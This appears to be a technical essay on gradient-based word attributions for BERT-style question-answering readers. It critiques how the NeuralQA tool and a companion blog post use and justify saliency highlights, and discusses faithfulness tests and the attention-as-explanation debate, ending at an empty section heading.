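# Gradient-based explanations of question-answering reader models, and the limits of inspecting them by eye

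## Reader models, gradients and what a highlighted word claims

A gradient-based explanation of a neural network is a set of scores, one for each piece of the input, computed from the gradient of the network's output. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when the numbers representing the input change slightly. In question answering, the network is often a reader model, or reader, which takes a question and a passage and returns an answer based on the passage. Researchers call each word's score an attribution. Software can colour the words of the question and passage by their attributions, and the coloured text is called a saliency map, heatmap or highlights.

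Highlighting words by gradient score came from image classification, where the same kind of score colours the pixels of a photograph. Developers want it because test-set accuracy doesn't show how a model arrives at its answers. *NeuralQA* (Dibia, 2020), a software library for question answering, offers highlights for "qualitative inspection of model behaviour", which means judging a model by looking at its outputs and highlights on chosen examples, without a measured test. What such a judgement can establish depends on what the scores measure and how the viewer interprets them.

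### How an extractive reader picks its answer

An extractive reader answers a question by choosing the start and end of a span, or run of words, in the passage. Researchers commonly train and test such readers on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. For *SQuAD* (2016), Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and mark the answers in the text, producing 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 articles. One paragraph describes precipitation as condensed water vapour "that falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the single word "gravity". SQuAD doesn't list candidate answers, so in principle the reader chooses among all the spans in a passage, and a 150-word passage contains 11,325 of them.

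*BERT*, by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), describes a reader that makes this choice with very few task-specific components. BERT is a language model that they first trained on large amounts of unlabelled text and then adapted, or fine-tuned, to particular tasks, including question answering.

1. The software joins the question and the passage into one sequence and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token an input vector, a list of several hundred numbers that encodes the token, its position, and whether it belongs to the question or the passage.
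2. The layers of the network mix these vectors with one another. What comes out for passage word $i$ is a new vector $T_i$ that depends on the words around it and on the question.
3. Fine-tuning adds two more vectors, $S$ for starts and $E$ for ends. The dot product $S \cdot T_i$ is the start score of word $i$, and $E \cdot T_i$ is its end score.
4. The reader returns the span from $i$ to $j$, with $j$ not before $i$, that has the highest sum $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$.

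A softmax function turns the start scores into probabilities that add up to 1 over the passage:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}$$

The end scores go through the same function. Training raises the probabilities of the correct start and end. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) teaches the same method, and *Tourism Question Answer System in Indian Language using Domain-Adapted Foundation Models* (2025) still fine-tunes BERT and the related model RoBERTa with start and end classifiers.

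The best system from Devlin and colleagues, a combination of seven models, reached an F1 score of 93.2 on SQuAD, compared with 91.2 for humans. F1 measures only the word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one, so a model can score that well while relying on words that no careful person would rely on.

An attribution method explains a single number, but the reader gives every passage word a start score and an end score. Anyone explaining an answer must therefore choose whether to explain the probability of the chosen start, that of the chosen end, or some combination. The softmax also makes each probability depend on the scores of all the other words, so a passage word can raise the probability of "gravity" without changing its score, by lowering the score of a competing answer such as "ice crystals".

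### Four ways to score a word

Write $F(x)$ for the chosen output on the input $x$, and $e_i$ for the input vector of word $i$.

Leave-one-out is the most direct method. It removes one word, runs the model again, and takes the difference:

$$a_i = F(x) - F(x_{-i})$$

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, scored words this way in models that judge whether a film review is favourable, using the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some scores were negative, which means that the model did better without the word. For example, deleting "skip" from "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" helped one model to recognise praise. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) uses the plain difference in the formula above and takes $F$ to be the probability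 of the model's own prediction, so the method can explain wrong answers as well as right ones. The drawback is that $n$ words need $n$ further runs of the model. A BERT reader accepts up to 512 tokens, so explaining a single answer may take hundreds of runs.

The vanilla gradient needs no removals. Because $e_i$ is a list of numbers, the gradient with respect to it is a list too, and the method takes its length:

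$$a_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert$$

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains the case of a single input number, where the score is the absolute value of the derivative. The inputs with the highest scores are those where a small change moves the output most. For a word, the length of the gradient is never negative either, so a word that counts towards the answer can look the same as one that counts against it.

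Gradient times input keeps the sign. It takes the dot product of the gradient with the word's own vector:

$$a_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) points out that this is a first-order approximation of the change in the output when the input is set to zero. It takes the slope at the actual input and extends it in a straight line to zero. Feng and colleagues treat it as an efficient substitute for leave-one-out, since one forward and one backward pass score all the words. They report that in their experiments it selected the same words for removal as an exhaustive search did.

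Integrated gradients is the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It starts from a baseline input $x'$, an uninformative input such as an empty question, and moves in a straight line from there to the real input, adding up gradients on the way. For a single number $x_i$ in the input vectors,

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

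and the score of a word is the sum over the numbers in its vector. In practice a program computes the gradient at a series of evenly spaced points and averages. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation model, which was highly non-linear, needed between 100 and 1,000.

The user chooses the baseline, and that choice changes what the scores mean. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero vectors. These correspond to no actual sentence, but Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, so a zero vector can represent a lack of importance. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) uses an empty question as the baseline and leaves the passage in place. The difference $x_i - x'_i$ is then zero for every passage word,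 so the passage gets no attribution and the scores divide up only the question's contribution.

### Why gradients, and where they are exact

Gradients are attractive because they are fast to compute and because they extend a familiar way of inspecting linear models, where practitioners had long multiplied each coefficient by the value of its feature. If $F = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, the gradient with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$, and $w_ix_i$ is the amount that setting $x_i$ to zero removes from the output. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, leave-one-out and integrated gradients (with a zero baseline) all give the same scores on a linear model, and that these scores correctly predict the effect of removing any set of inputs.

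The vanilla gradient differs from the other methods even there, and Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with an investment example. Suppose capital in ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, and someone puts \$100,000 into the first investment and \$1,000 into the second. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar would add more to the final capital if it went into the second. Gradient times input gives \$105,000 and \$10,000, so most of the final \$115,000 came from the first. Both rankings are correct, but a person who uses the vanilla gradient to judge where the money came from gets the order backwards.

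Neural networks are not linear, and Feng and colleagues warn that a heatmap nevertheless suggests a weighted sum of words. Integrated gradients answers part of this worry with a list of properties that hold for non-linear networks too:

- The attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the change in the output between the baseline input and the real one. Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness, and they advise users to check the sum, because a mismatch means that the program took too few steps.
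- An input on which the output does not depend gets exactly zero.
- Two inputs that play interchangeable roles, with equal values in the baseline and in the real input, get equal scores.
- Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, whatever their internal construction.

Plain gradients fail a related requirement. If the real input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature should get a nonzero score. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though $x$ is responsible for the entire output.

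Mudrakarta and colleagues write in an informal summary that influential variables always get some attribution, but the formal requirement covers only the case where the input and baseline differ in a single feature. The paper by Sundararajan and colleagues contains a counterexample to the broader claim, $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zero. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is the smaller of the two, so integrated gradients gives it the full score of 1 and gives $x_2$ nothing. Yet setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. A word can therefore stay uncoloured under integrated gradients even though the model needs it to produce its answer. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a rival method from the theory of cost sharing that would split the credit equally, and they concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat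 subjective".

### A toy reader that finds the same fact twice

Passages often repeat themselves, and repetition is enough to drive the methods apart. Let $x_i$ be 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Words 1 and 2 state the same fact, either of them suffices, and word 3 is a weak extra hint:

$$F = \min(1, x_1 + x_2) + 0.1\,x_3$$

With all three words present, the output is 1.1. The core of the example comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which shows a small network with two inputs whose joint effect levels off, or saturates, in this way.

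| Method | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The gradient is zero for words 1 and 2 because $x_1 + x_2 = 2$ lies well inside the flat region, where a small change doesn't affect the output. Leave-one-out also gives them zero, because when either word is removed, the other still supplies the fact. Integrated gradients moves all three inputs up from zero together. The gradients for words 1 and 2 are 1 during the first half of the path, where $x_1 + x_2$ is below 1, and 0 during the second half, so each word gets 0.5. Word 3 has a gradient of 0.1 throughout, so it gets 0.1. The total is 1.1, as completeness requires.

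Removing words 1 and 2 together lowers the output by 1.0. Integrated gradients predicts this correctly, since its scores of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1.0, while the other methods predict no change. Removing word 1 alone changes nothing, as leave-one-out correctly predicts, but integrated gradients predicts a loss of 0.5. Ancona and colleagues show that none of these methods can produce scores that get every such prediction right unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per word cannot represent how words combine.

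None of the methods is wrong, because they measure different things. The gradient shows whether a small change to a word would move the output, leave-one-out shows whether the answer would survive the loss of one word, and methods such as integrated gradients divide the whole output among the words that produced it. That division depends on the baseline. If the baseline already contains word 1, the output is in the flat region from the start, and integrated gradients gives $(0, 0, 0.1)$ like the other methods. Highlights are rarely labelled with the method and baseline, and a person who sees only word 3 in colour will naturally conclude that the model ignored the fact and relied on the hint. Many tools also rescale the scores for display, so a lone 0.1 can appear in the darkest shade.

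### Faithful and plausible explanations

The conclusion that the toy reader relied on the hint is false, but a viewer can't tell that from the picture. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Highlights are faithful if the coloured words are the ones the output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg consider an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to be possibly the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual grounds.

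They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility and should play no part in tests of faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Ancona and colleagues similarly argue that judging heatmaps by eye favours methods whose maps match the viewer's expectations over methods that may be closer to the network's behaviour.

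Highlights that help users make better decisions don't necessarily reflect the model's reasons either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with coloured punctuation, so the highlights would improve their decisions despite having nothing to do with the model's reasons.

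The deletion test is a common way to test faithfulness without asking people. The tester removes the highest-scored words from the input, runs the model again, and measures how far its confidence in its original answer falls. If the highlights are faithful, the fall should be large. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe the reverse check, removing the lowest-scored words, which should leave the answer unchanged. They describe two formal measures of the same idea as well. Comprehensiveness is the effect of removing the high-scored words, and sufficiency is the effect of keeping only those words. The main flaw of deletion tests is that a text with missing words may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

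The toy reader shows that even a clean deletion test can favour different methods depending on how many words are deleted. Leave-one-out ranks word 3 first, and deleting that word lowers the output by 0.1. Integrated gradients ranks words 1 and 2 first, and deleting only one of them leaves the output unchanged. After two deletions, the output has fallen by 0.1 with the leave-one-out ranking and by 1.0 with the integrated gradients ranking. Ancona and colleagues observed the same reversal in a real network that recognises handwritten digits. On an image of a zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, and leave-one-out did not. Deleting pixels in leave-one-out order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, deleting them in integrated gradients order had the larger effect.

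Given results like these, a simple label of "faithful" or "unfaithful" is not much use, and Jacovi and Goldberg ask for degrees of faithfulness, established for a particular model, task or kind of input. They also note that heatmaps assume that different words contribute independently, but in the toy reader this assumption fails with two words.

### What people infer from a highlight

The weakest inference a person can draw from a coloured word is that the model used it. In the toy reader, this holds for every word that any of the methods colours. The reverse inference, that the model did not use an uncoloured word, fails for words 1 and 2 under three of the four methods. People who inspect a reader model to find out what it overlooks rely on this reverse inference.

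Changing a highlighted word may not change the answer, though a person might expect it to. In the toy example, integrated gradients colours words 1 and 2 most strongly, yet deleting either one has no effect. The expectation also doesn't specify the kind of change. Deleting a word, replacing it with a synonym and replacing it with its opposite are different edits, and a real reader model may respond to one and not the others. A gradient describes none of these edits directly, because a slightly altered word vector is usually not the vector of any word.

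The boldest inference from the highlights is that the model reasoned as a person would. Suppose a reader model answers "gravity" to the question about precipitation, and the highlighted words are "causes" and "fall" in the question and "falls under" in the passage. As Rajpurkar and colleagues describe, a person might get there by finding the words "falls under gravity" and understanding that "under" introduces a cause, not a place. A model that returns whatever noun follows "falls under" would give the same answer and could well produce the same highlights. Sundararajan and colleagues state that their method addresses neither the interactions between input features nor the logic the network uses.

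People can test whether a reader model is matching words by editing the passage and asking the question again. Researchers call the edited passage a counterfactual. If the new passage mentions that rainfall data "falls under the remit of the weather service", and the model now gives "the remit of the weather service" as the cause of rain, it was matching words.

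## NeuralQA: word highlights built into a question-answering tool

NeuralQA is an open-source software library for asking questions of a large collection of documents. Dibia built it at Cloudera Fast Forward Labs, an applied machine-learning research group, because existing tools were hard to set up and covered only part of the task. A reader model needs a passage to read, and in a company archive the right passage isn't known in advance. NeuralQA therefore searches the documents first, passes the results to a reader, and then colours the words that the reader's answer was sensitive to.

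### The tool and its users

A question goes through four stages:

1. An optional query expander suggests extra search terms. It hides the nouns and adjectives of the question one at a time, skipping names, and BERT predicts words that would fit the gap. The user chooses which suggestions to add. In one of Dibia's examples BERT suggests "macintosh" and "personal", while a method based on fixed word vectors suggests kinds of fruit.
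2. The retriever ranks documents by the keywords they share with the query. It can also shorten a long document by keeping only the best-matching fragments, for example cutting 10,000 tokens to 400.
3. The reader, a BERT-style extractive model, looks for an answer span in each document, and the tool sorts the answers by their start and end probabilities.
4. The interface lists the answers and can show gradient highlights over the question and passage for each one.

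The gradient highlights cover only the third stage, the reader. If the retriever misses the right document, or the shortening step cuts out the right sentence, the reader never receives the words that matter, and the highlights can't reveal the mistake. The interface also marks the keywords that made a document rank highly, but this explains only the search.

Dibia describes two imaginary users. Janice, a data scientist, has fine-tuned several reader models to answer questions about financial data, and wants to understand how they behave and let her team try them out. Candice runs an internal search service and wants to add short answers to its results, which doesn't require the highlights. The highlights are for people like Janice, and for the hobbyists, researchers and junior data scientists who Dibia says also want to inspect their own models on their own documents. These models are worth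 inspecting because, as Dibia notes, readers fail in counter-intuitive ways on specialised documents.

The idea for the highlights came from *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019), a toolkit that offered gradient explanations for many kinds of language model, including two readers. It treats the model's own answer as the correct label, computes the gradient of the training loss, and takes the length of that gradient for each token. In one demonstration, BERT fills a blank in a sentence about someone who rushed to the emergency room to see "her patient". BERT gives "nurse" a probability of 47.1% and "doctor" 10.0%, and the highlighted words include "her" and "emergency". Wallace and colleagues take this to show that BERT uses the gendered pronoun. Changing "her" to "his" and comparing the probabilities would test that directly.

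*AllenNLP Interpret* also contains tools that change the input. One of them, HotFlip, uses the gradient to choose replacement words and swaps them in until the prediction changes. In a favourable film review, replacing "anyone" with "inadequate" turned the model's prediction negative. Dibia adopted the highlights in their simplest form and left out the automatic edits. A NeuralQA user can still test a highlight by hand by pasting in a passage, changing a word and asking the question again.

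Dibia doesn't evaluate the explanations in the paper. At the end, Dibia promises an empirical evaluation of the query expander and the document-shortening method, and lists "additional model explanation methods" among the planned features, but doesn't mention any plan to test the existing explanation method.

### From gradient to coloured word

The paper names vanilla gradients as its method but does not give the calculation. A companion blog post, Fast Forward Labs' *How to Explain HuggingFace BERT for Question Answering NLP Models* (2020), includes code for it, and Dibia's website has a full copy of the post. The post shows the scores as bars, and Dibia says in it that a user interface will follow.

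1. The program cuts the question and passage into tokens and turns each token into a one-hot vector. This is a list with one entry for every token in BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000, with a 1 at the token's own entry and 0 everywhere else. The detour is necessary because a token's number in the vocabulary is an integer, and a program can't differentiate with respect to an integer.
2. It multiplies each one-hot vector by the table of word vectors, which picks out the vector of that token, and runs the reader.
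3. It finds the reader's chosen start $s$ and end $t$ and masks all the other scores, leaving $S \cdot T_s$ and $E \cdot T_t$.
4. It computes the gradients of these two scores with respect to every one-hot entry and adds them, which amounts to explaining the sum $F = S \cdot T_s + E \cdot T_t$.
5. For each token in the input, it takes the length of the resulting list of about 30,000 derivatives.
6. It divides all the lengths by the largest one, so that the tallest bar is always 1.

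Write $w_v$ for the vector of vocabulary token $v$. By the chain rule, the derivative for entry $v$ at position $i$ is $w_v \cdot \partial F / \partial e_i$, so the height of the bar is

$$b_i = \frac{a_i}{\max_j a_j}, \qquad a_i = \sqrt{\sum_v \left( w_v \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i} \right)^2}$$

The masking in step 3 leaves rival answers out of the explanation. A passage word that helps "gravity" win only by lowering the score of "ice crystals" gets no bar, because the program uses only the raw scores of the winning span. The loss in *AllenNLP Interpret* does include rival answers, because it depends on the probabilities. The code also calls the span the reader picked "correct", whether or not it is right.

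Adding the two gradients can also hide a word that affects both ends of the answer. If the word raises the start score and lowers the end score by the same amount, and the same is true of every possible substitute, its derivatives cancel and its bar disappears.

The length in step 5 drops the sign, like any vanilla gradient. It also changes what the score measures, because it combines all 30,000 derivatives at a position, and only one of them concerns the word actually present. Each derivative measures how $F$ would change if the program mixed in a little of one vocabulary word there. The derivative for the present word, $w_v \cdot \partial F / \partial e_i$ with $v$ set to that word, is gradient times input for the word's own vector.

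A three-word vocabulary of "rain", "falls" and "snow" is enough to show the effect. Suppose the input is "rain falls" and the derivatives are as follows.

| Word present | Derivative for "rain" | Derivative for "falls" | Derivative for "snow" | Length | Bar | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 0 | 3 | −4 | 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| falls | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |

"Rain" gets the tallest bar, although its own gradient entry is zero, because other words in its place would change the score. "Falls" is the only word that contributes under gradient times input, but its bar is less than half as high. With a real vocabulary, the word in the text is one entry in 30,000. The bars therefore show how sensitive the answer is to the choice of word at each position, which helps someone looking for words to swap. They do not show how much the words in the text contribute.

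Dividing the scores by the largest one removes their scale. The vanilla gradient gives the toy reader's three words the scores (0, 0, 0.1), which become (0, 0, 1) after division. The weak hint now has a full-height bar, while the two words that supplied nearly the whole output have none. Users also can't compare bars between two passages. Gradient lengths of (10, 1, 1) become bars of (1, 0.1, 0.1), and lengths of (0.5, 0.4, 0.4) become (1, 0.8, 0.8). The reader looks much more responsive to the second passage, although every gradient there is smaller.

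### Four readers, eight passages

Dibia's group had been trying readers on legal documents, with mixed results, and wanted to know why the readers failed. For the post, the group ran four readers on eight randomly chosen question-passage pairs. DistilBERT is a smaller, faster version of BERT, and SQuAD 2 is a later version of the SQuAD dataset that adds questions the passage doesn't answer.

| Reader | Size | Answers returned | Correct answers |
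|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, trained on SQuAD 1 | 261 MB | 5 of 8 | 2 |
| DistilBERT, trained on SQuAD 2 | 265 MB | 7 of 8 | 7 |
| BERT base | 433 MB | 5 of 8 | 5 |
| BERT large | 1.34 GB | 7 of 8 | 7 |

Most of the practical advice in the post follows from the last two columns. Fast Forward Labs conclude that a larger model helps in some cases but takes almost three times as long to run, that the small DistilBERT trained on SQuAD 2 performs about as well as BERT large, and that nobody should use readers trained on SQuAD 1. Marking the answers is enough to reach all of these conclusions, without looking at any highlights. The conclusions also rest on only eight questions. The gap between BERT base and BERT large is two questions, and according to the caption, the answers may vary slightly from run to run. The largest gap is between the two DistilBERT readers, with 2 and 7 correct answers,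 but it comes from a single pair of models.

The post draws two other conclusions from the bars. The first is that when a reader finds no answer and selects only a special marker at the start of the input, most words have low bars, so the bars could be combined with the reader's probabilities into a better measure of confidence. The rescaling undermines this proposal, because low bars on most words show only that one token has a much larger gradient than the rest, as in the (10, 1, 1) example. The reader may still be sensitive to the passage. In these cases the program also explains the score of the marker rather than that of an answer. A confidence measure might still work, but it would have to use the gradient lengths before division and be tested on many more questions.

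The bars also show that a reader sometimes "appears to be responsive to the right tokens" and still returns no answer. If the right words can be highlighted when a reader fails, then seeing them highlighted when it succeeds is weak evidence that it found the answer for the right reasons.

The post's leading example shows how tempting that inference is. Asked "Macedonia was under the rule of which country?", BERT base correctly answers Achaemenid Persia, with a high bar on "subordinate". The post counts this in BERT base's favor because the word makes sense. DistilBERT gives a different answer. It also has a high bar on "subordinate", but a higher one on "dominant", and the post explains that the model put more weight on "dominant" and chose an answer near it.

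Either explanation may be true. But the bars have no sign, so "dominant" could be lowering the score of DistilBERT's answer. The post may also have the order of events backwards. The program computes the gradient for whichever span the reader has chosen, and the words around a span may well influence its score, so a reader that chose the wrong span for another reason could produce the same bars. Deleting "dominant" and rerunning DistilBERT would help to separate these possibilities, but the post reports no such check. It judges the bars by whether they fit an account that a person finds sensible, which measures plausibility.

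Alsubhi, Jamal and Alhothali (2021), in *Pre-trained Transformer-based Approach for Arabic Question Answering*, compared Arabic reader models on several datasets and then used the post's method to explain one of them, a large version of AraBERT. They argue that users need to know why a system answers incorrectly. They show one figure of highlights for the model trained on TyDiQA-GoldP, which Arabic speakers wrote directly in Arabic, and one for the same model trained on AQAD, which was collected automatically.

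Alsubhi and colleagues report from the two figures that the first model returns correct answers and the second does not. Their accuracy tables had already established this difference much more firmly, with F1 scores of 86.49 and 40.23. They attribute low scores on AQAD to the quality of the dataset, which may be right, but they don't connect that explanation to any coloured word or test the highlights.

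### Do simple gradients pass a sanity check?

To justify its choice of method, the post cites research suggesting that simple gradients are "stable, and faithful to the model/data generating process" compared with more sophisticated methods such as GradCAM and integrated gradients (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*).

The main test by Adebayo and colleagues compares saliency maps for the same input before and after a trained network's weights are replaced with random numbers. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a method that explains the trained network should give a very different map after the change. If the map stays the same, it doesn't depend on what the network learned, and the method can't help anyone debug the network. In one version of the test, they started at the output layer and worked down until the whole network was random.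 In the other, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact.

All the networks worked on images. Inception v3 recognised objects in photographs, Inception v4 estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, and smaller networks classified handwritten digits and clothing. The results differed by method.

| Method | How it differs from the plain gradient | After randomisation |
|---|---|---|
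| Gradient | | The map changes: pass |
| GradCAM | Uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, a late stage of the network | The map changes: pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network | No change: fail |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation | No change: fail |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Multiply by the input, or by its difference from the baseline | Mixed |

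The results are mixed because they depend on the measure. With a photograph of a bird, a viewer could still make out the bird in the integrated gradients map after several blocks of the network had been randomized. A rank correlation of the absolute scores also found the old and new maps similar. When the scores kept their signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps can still look similar because these methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, which leaves an outline of the picture even when the gradient is meaningless.

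Guided backpropagation was the most alarming case. On one of the bone X-rays, its maps for a trained network and for one with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, also produced pictures much like some of the saliency maps.

This is some support for simple gradients, but much less than the post claims. GradCAM also passed the test, so the paper gives no reason to prefer simple gradients to it. The method that failed was Guided GradCAM, and the similar name may have caused a mix-up. The paper also did not test stability, meaning whether similar inputs produce similar maps, and it mentions earlier work in which people deliberately manipulated saliency maps.

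A method can pass the test and still be unfaithful. The test can expose a method that ignores the weights, but many methods that depend on the weights are still poor explanations. For instance, the vanilla gradient would respond to a change in the weights of the toy reader's hint and still give zero to both words that state the fact. Adebayo and colleagues present their tests as checks to run before using a method, not as proof that a map is correct.

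In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the test on a BERT model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, using integrated gradients with and without multiplication by the input. On images, the multiplied version kept its outline, as before. On text, both versions changed, and the typical similarity between the old and new maps was close to zero. The advantage of simple gradients over integrated gradients on photographs is therefore weak evidence about how the methods compare on a BERT reader.

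Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how they compute one score per word. They add up the values for each number in a word's vector, so positive and negative values cancel. The program in the post uses a vector length instead, which allows no cancellation, so even this result on text doesn't transfer to it directly.

Whether a method passes also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation on tasks built so that each picture contains more than one object but only one determines the label. This time guided backpropagation passed, as did the simple gradient, and the paper found no reason in this kind of test to prefer either. None of the three papers tried the test on a question-answering reader.

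The post draws on Adebayo and colleagues to recommend one method, but their more general warning about judging explanations by eye matters more for a tool built for visual inspection. They trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which can only be memorised, and noted that an analyst could mistake the resulting integrated gradients maps for legitimate explanations.

### Why the tool leaves out attention weights

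Dibia rejects BERT's attention weights as unfaithful and unintuitive for users, citing two papers. Each layer of BERT builds a new vector for a word as a weighted average of vectors at all the positions, and the attention weights are the weights in that average. They are positive and add up to 1. They would be easy to display because BERT produces them with every answer, without extra computation, and they seem to measure each word's importance.

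One is by Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation* (this is Byron Wallace; Eric Wallace wrote *AllenNLP Interpret*). They studied eight classification datasets and two question-answering tasks. Most of their evidence comes from recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word and has a single layer of attention on top. They found that attention weights often had little correlation with gradient scores or with leave-one-out. They then kept a trained network fixed and changed its attention weights, first by shuffling them and then by searching for the most different weights they could find. Very different weights often left the prediction almost unchanged. Jain and Wallace argue that if two incompatible sets of weights give the same prediction, neither can be treated as the explanation for it.

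Dibia's other source, *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019), reaches a milder conclusion. Serrano and Smith altered the attention weights of trained text classifiers and found that higher weights tended to have a larger effect on the prediction, but not reliably. Ranking the weights by gradient often predicted their effects better than ranking them by size.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accept that attention correlates poorly with other measures, but criticize the experiment with substitute weights. A trained network computes its attention weights using parameters learned together with the rest of the model, so substituting weights separately for each example doesn't show that any working model would attend that way. They also argue that attention may provide an explanation even if others exist.

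They supported this with classification experiments. First they made all the attention weights equal. This barely reduced accuracy on two news datasets, so those datasets couldn't be used to test whether attention explains anything. On the remaining datasets they trained complete rival models to make the same predictions with different attention. This worked, though the differences were less extreme than in the experiment by Jain and Wallace. On film reviews, one rival had clearly different attention and an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original.

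Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the weights of both models to a simple classifier that considers each word without its context. On the task of finding diabetes in hospital discharge notes, the classifier scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the rival model's weights and 0.404 with equal weights. The original attention had evidently picked out useful words, but on a similar task about anaemia the rival model's weights did just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can still serve as a plausible explanation of a prediction, but that people should hesitate to look to it for the one true, faithful account.

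For question answering, the evidence against attention is weaker than the title of the first paper suggests. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran no question-answering experiments, but they point out that in Jain and Wallace's results on questions about CNN news stories, shuffling the attention weights tended to disturb the predictions. A reader model takes two input texts, the question and the passage. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes a later study in which attention agreed with other importance measures on tasks with two input texts but not on tasks with one.

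The companion post gives a better reason for leaving attention out of a BERT tool. The base version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 sets of attention weights each, so the tool's designers would have to choose which of the 144 sets to show or how to combine them. Beyond the first layer, the weights also apply to vectors that already mix information from many words, so a high weight at the position of "gravity" doesn't necessarily mean that the word matters. These objections hold whichever side is right about the older networks.

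Using gradients instead of attention does not guarantee a faithful explanation, though. Jain and Wallace used gradients as a point of comparison and did not set out to validate them, but their results offer some support, since the gradient scores correlated well with leave-one-out. This evidence is more relevant to NeuralQA than a test on photographs, but it comes from much simpler networks than BERT, and leave-one-out can understate a word's importance when a passage states the same fact twice. In its survey of the debate, *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions researchers who ask why anyone worries about the faithfulness of attention when saliency methods already exist. That objection is convincing only if somebody has checked the saliency method on the model being explained.

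People still use attention as an explanation, sometimes with more checking than NeuralQA's gradients received. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case and highlights the sentences with the highest attention. The paper follows Wiegreffe and Pinter in treating attention as a partial explanation, then measures how the predictions change when the highlighted sentences are removed.

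## Integrated gradients on three question-answering systems

Fast Forward Labs judged their bars by whether they gave a plausible explanation. Mudrakarta and colleagues instead used highlights to guess which question words a system ignores, then changed the inputs and counted how many answers changed. They did this for three systems from 2017 and 2018, without retraining any of them. One answers questions about photographs, one about tables, and the third is an extractive reader for SQuAD passages. The researchers' premise is that most people are good at answering questions, so someone who can't check whether a huge test set resembles real use can still notice that an important word isn't highlighted.

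### An empty question as the baseline input

For all three systems, the baseline input is an empty question made entirely of padding, the filler that brings short inputs up to a fixed length. The photograph, table or passage stays the same, so the scores measure only the question's contribution.

For the image system, they omit every example in which the empty question gets the same top answer as the real one, because the attributions are uninformative in such cases, they explain. This follows from completeness. If "yes" has a probability of 0.80 with the question and 0.78 without it, the word scores add up to only 0.02, but the display would still rescale the largest to full colour.

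The filter removes more examples than this reason justifies. An answer can stay the same while its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.90, which leaves 0.60 to divide among the question words. The filter also removes the examples in which the system depends least on the question, although Mudrakarta and colleagues were looking for that fault. They don't report how many examples they removed. But the image system keeps 44.3% of its 61.1% accuracy when every question is empty, so it gets about 27% of the questions right without seeing them. Most of those examples are probably among the ones removed, and a person browsing the remaining highlights would overestimate how much the system uses the question.

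### Sentences added to the passage

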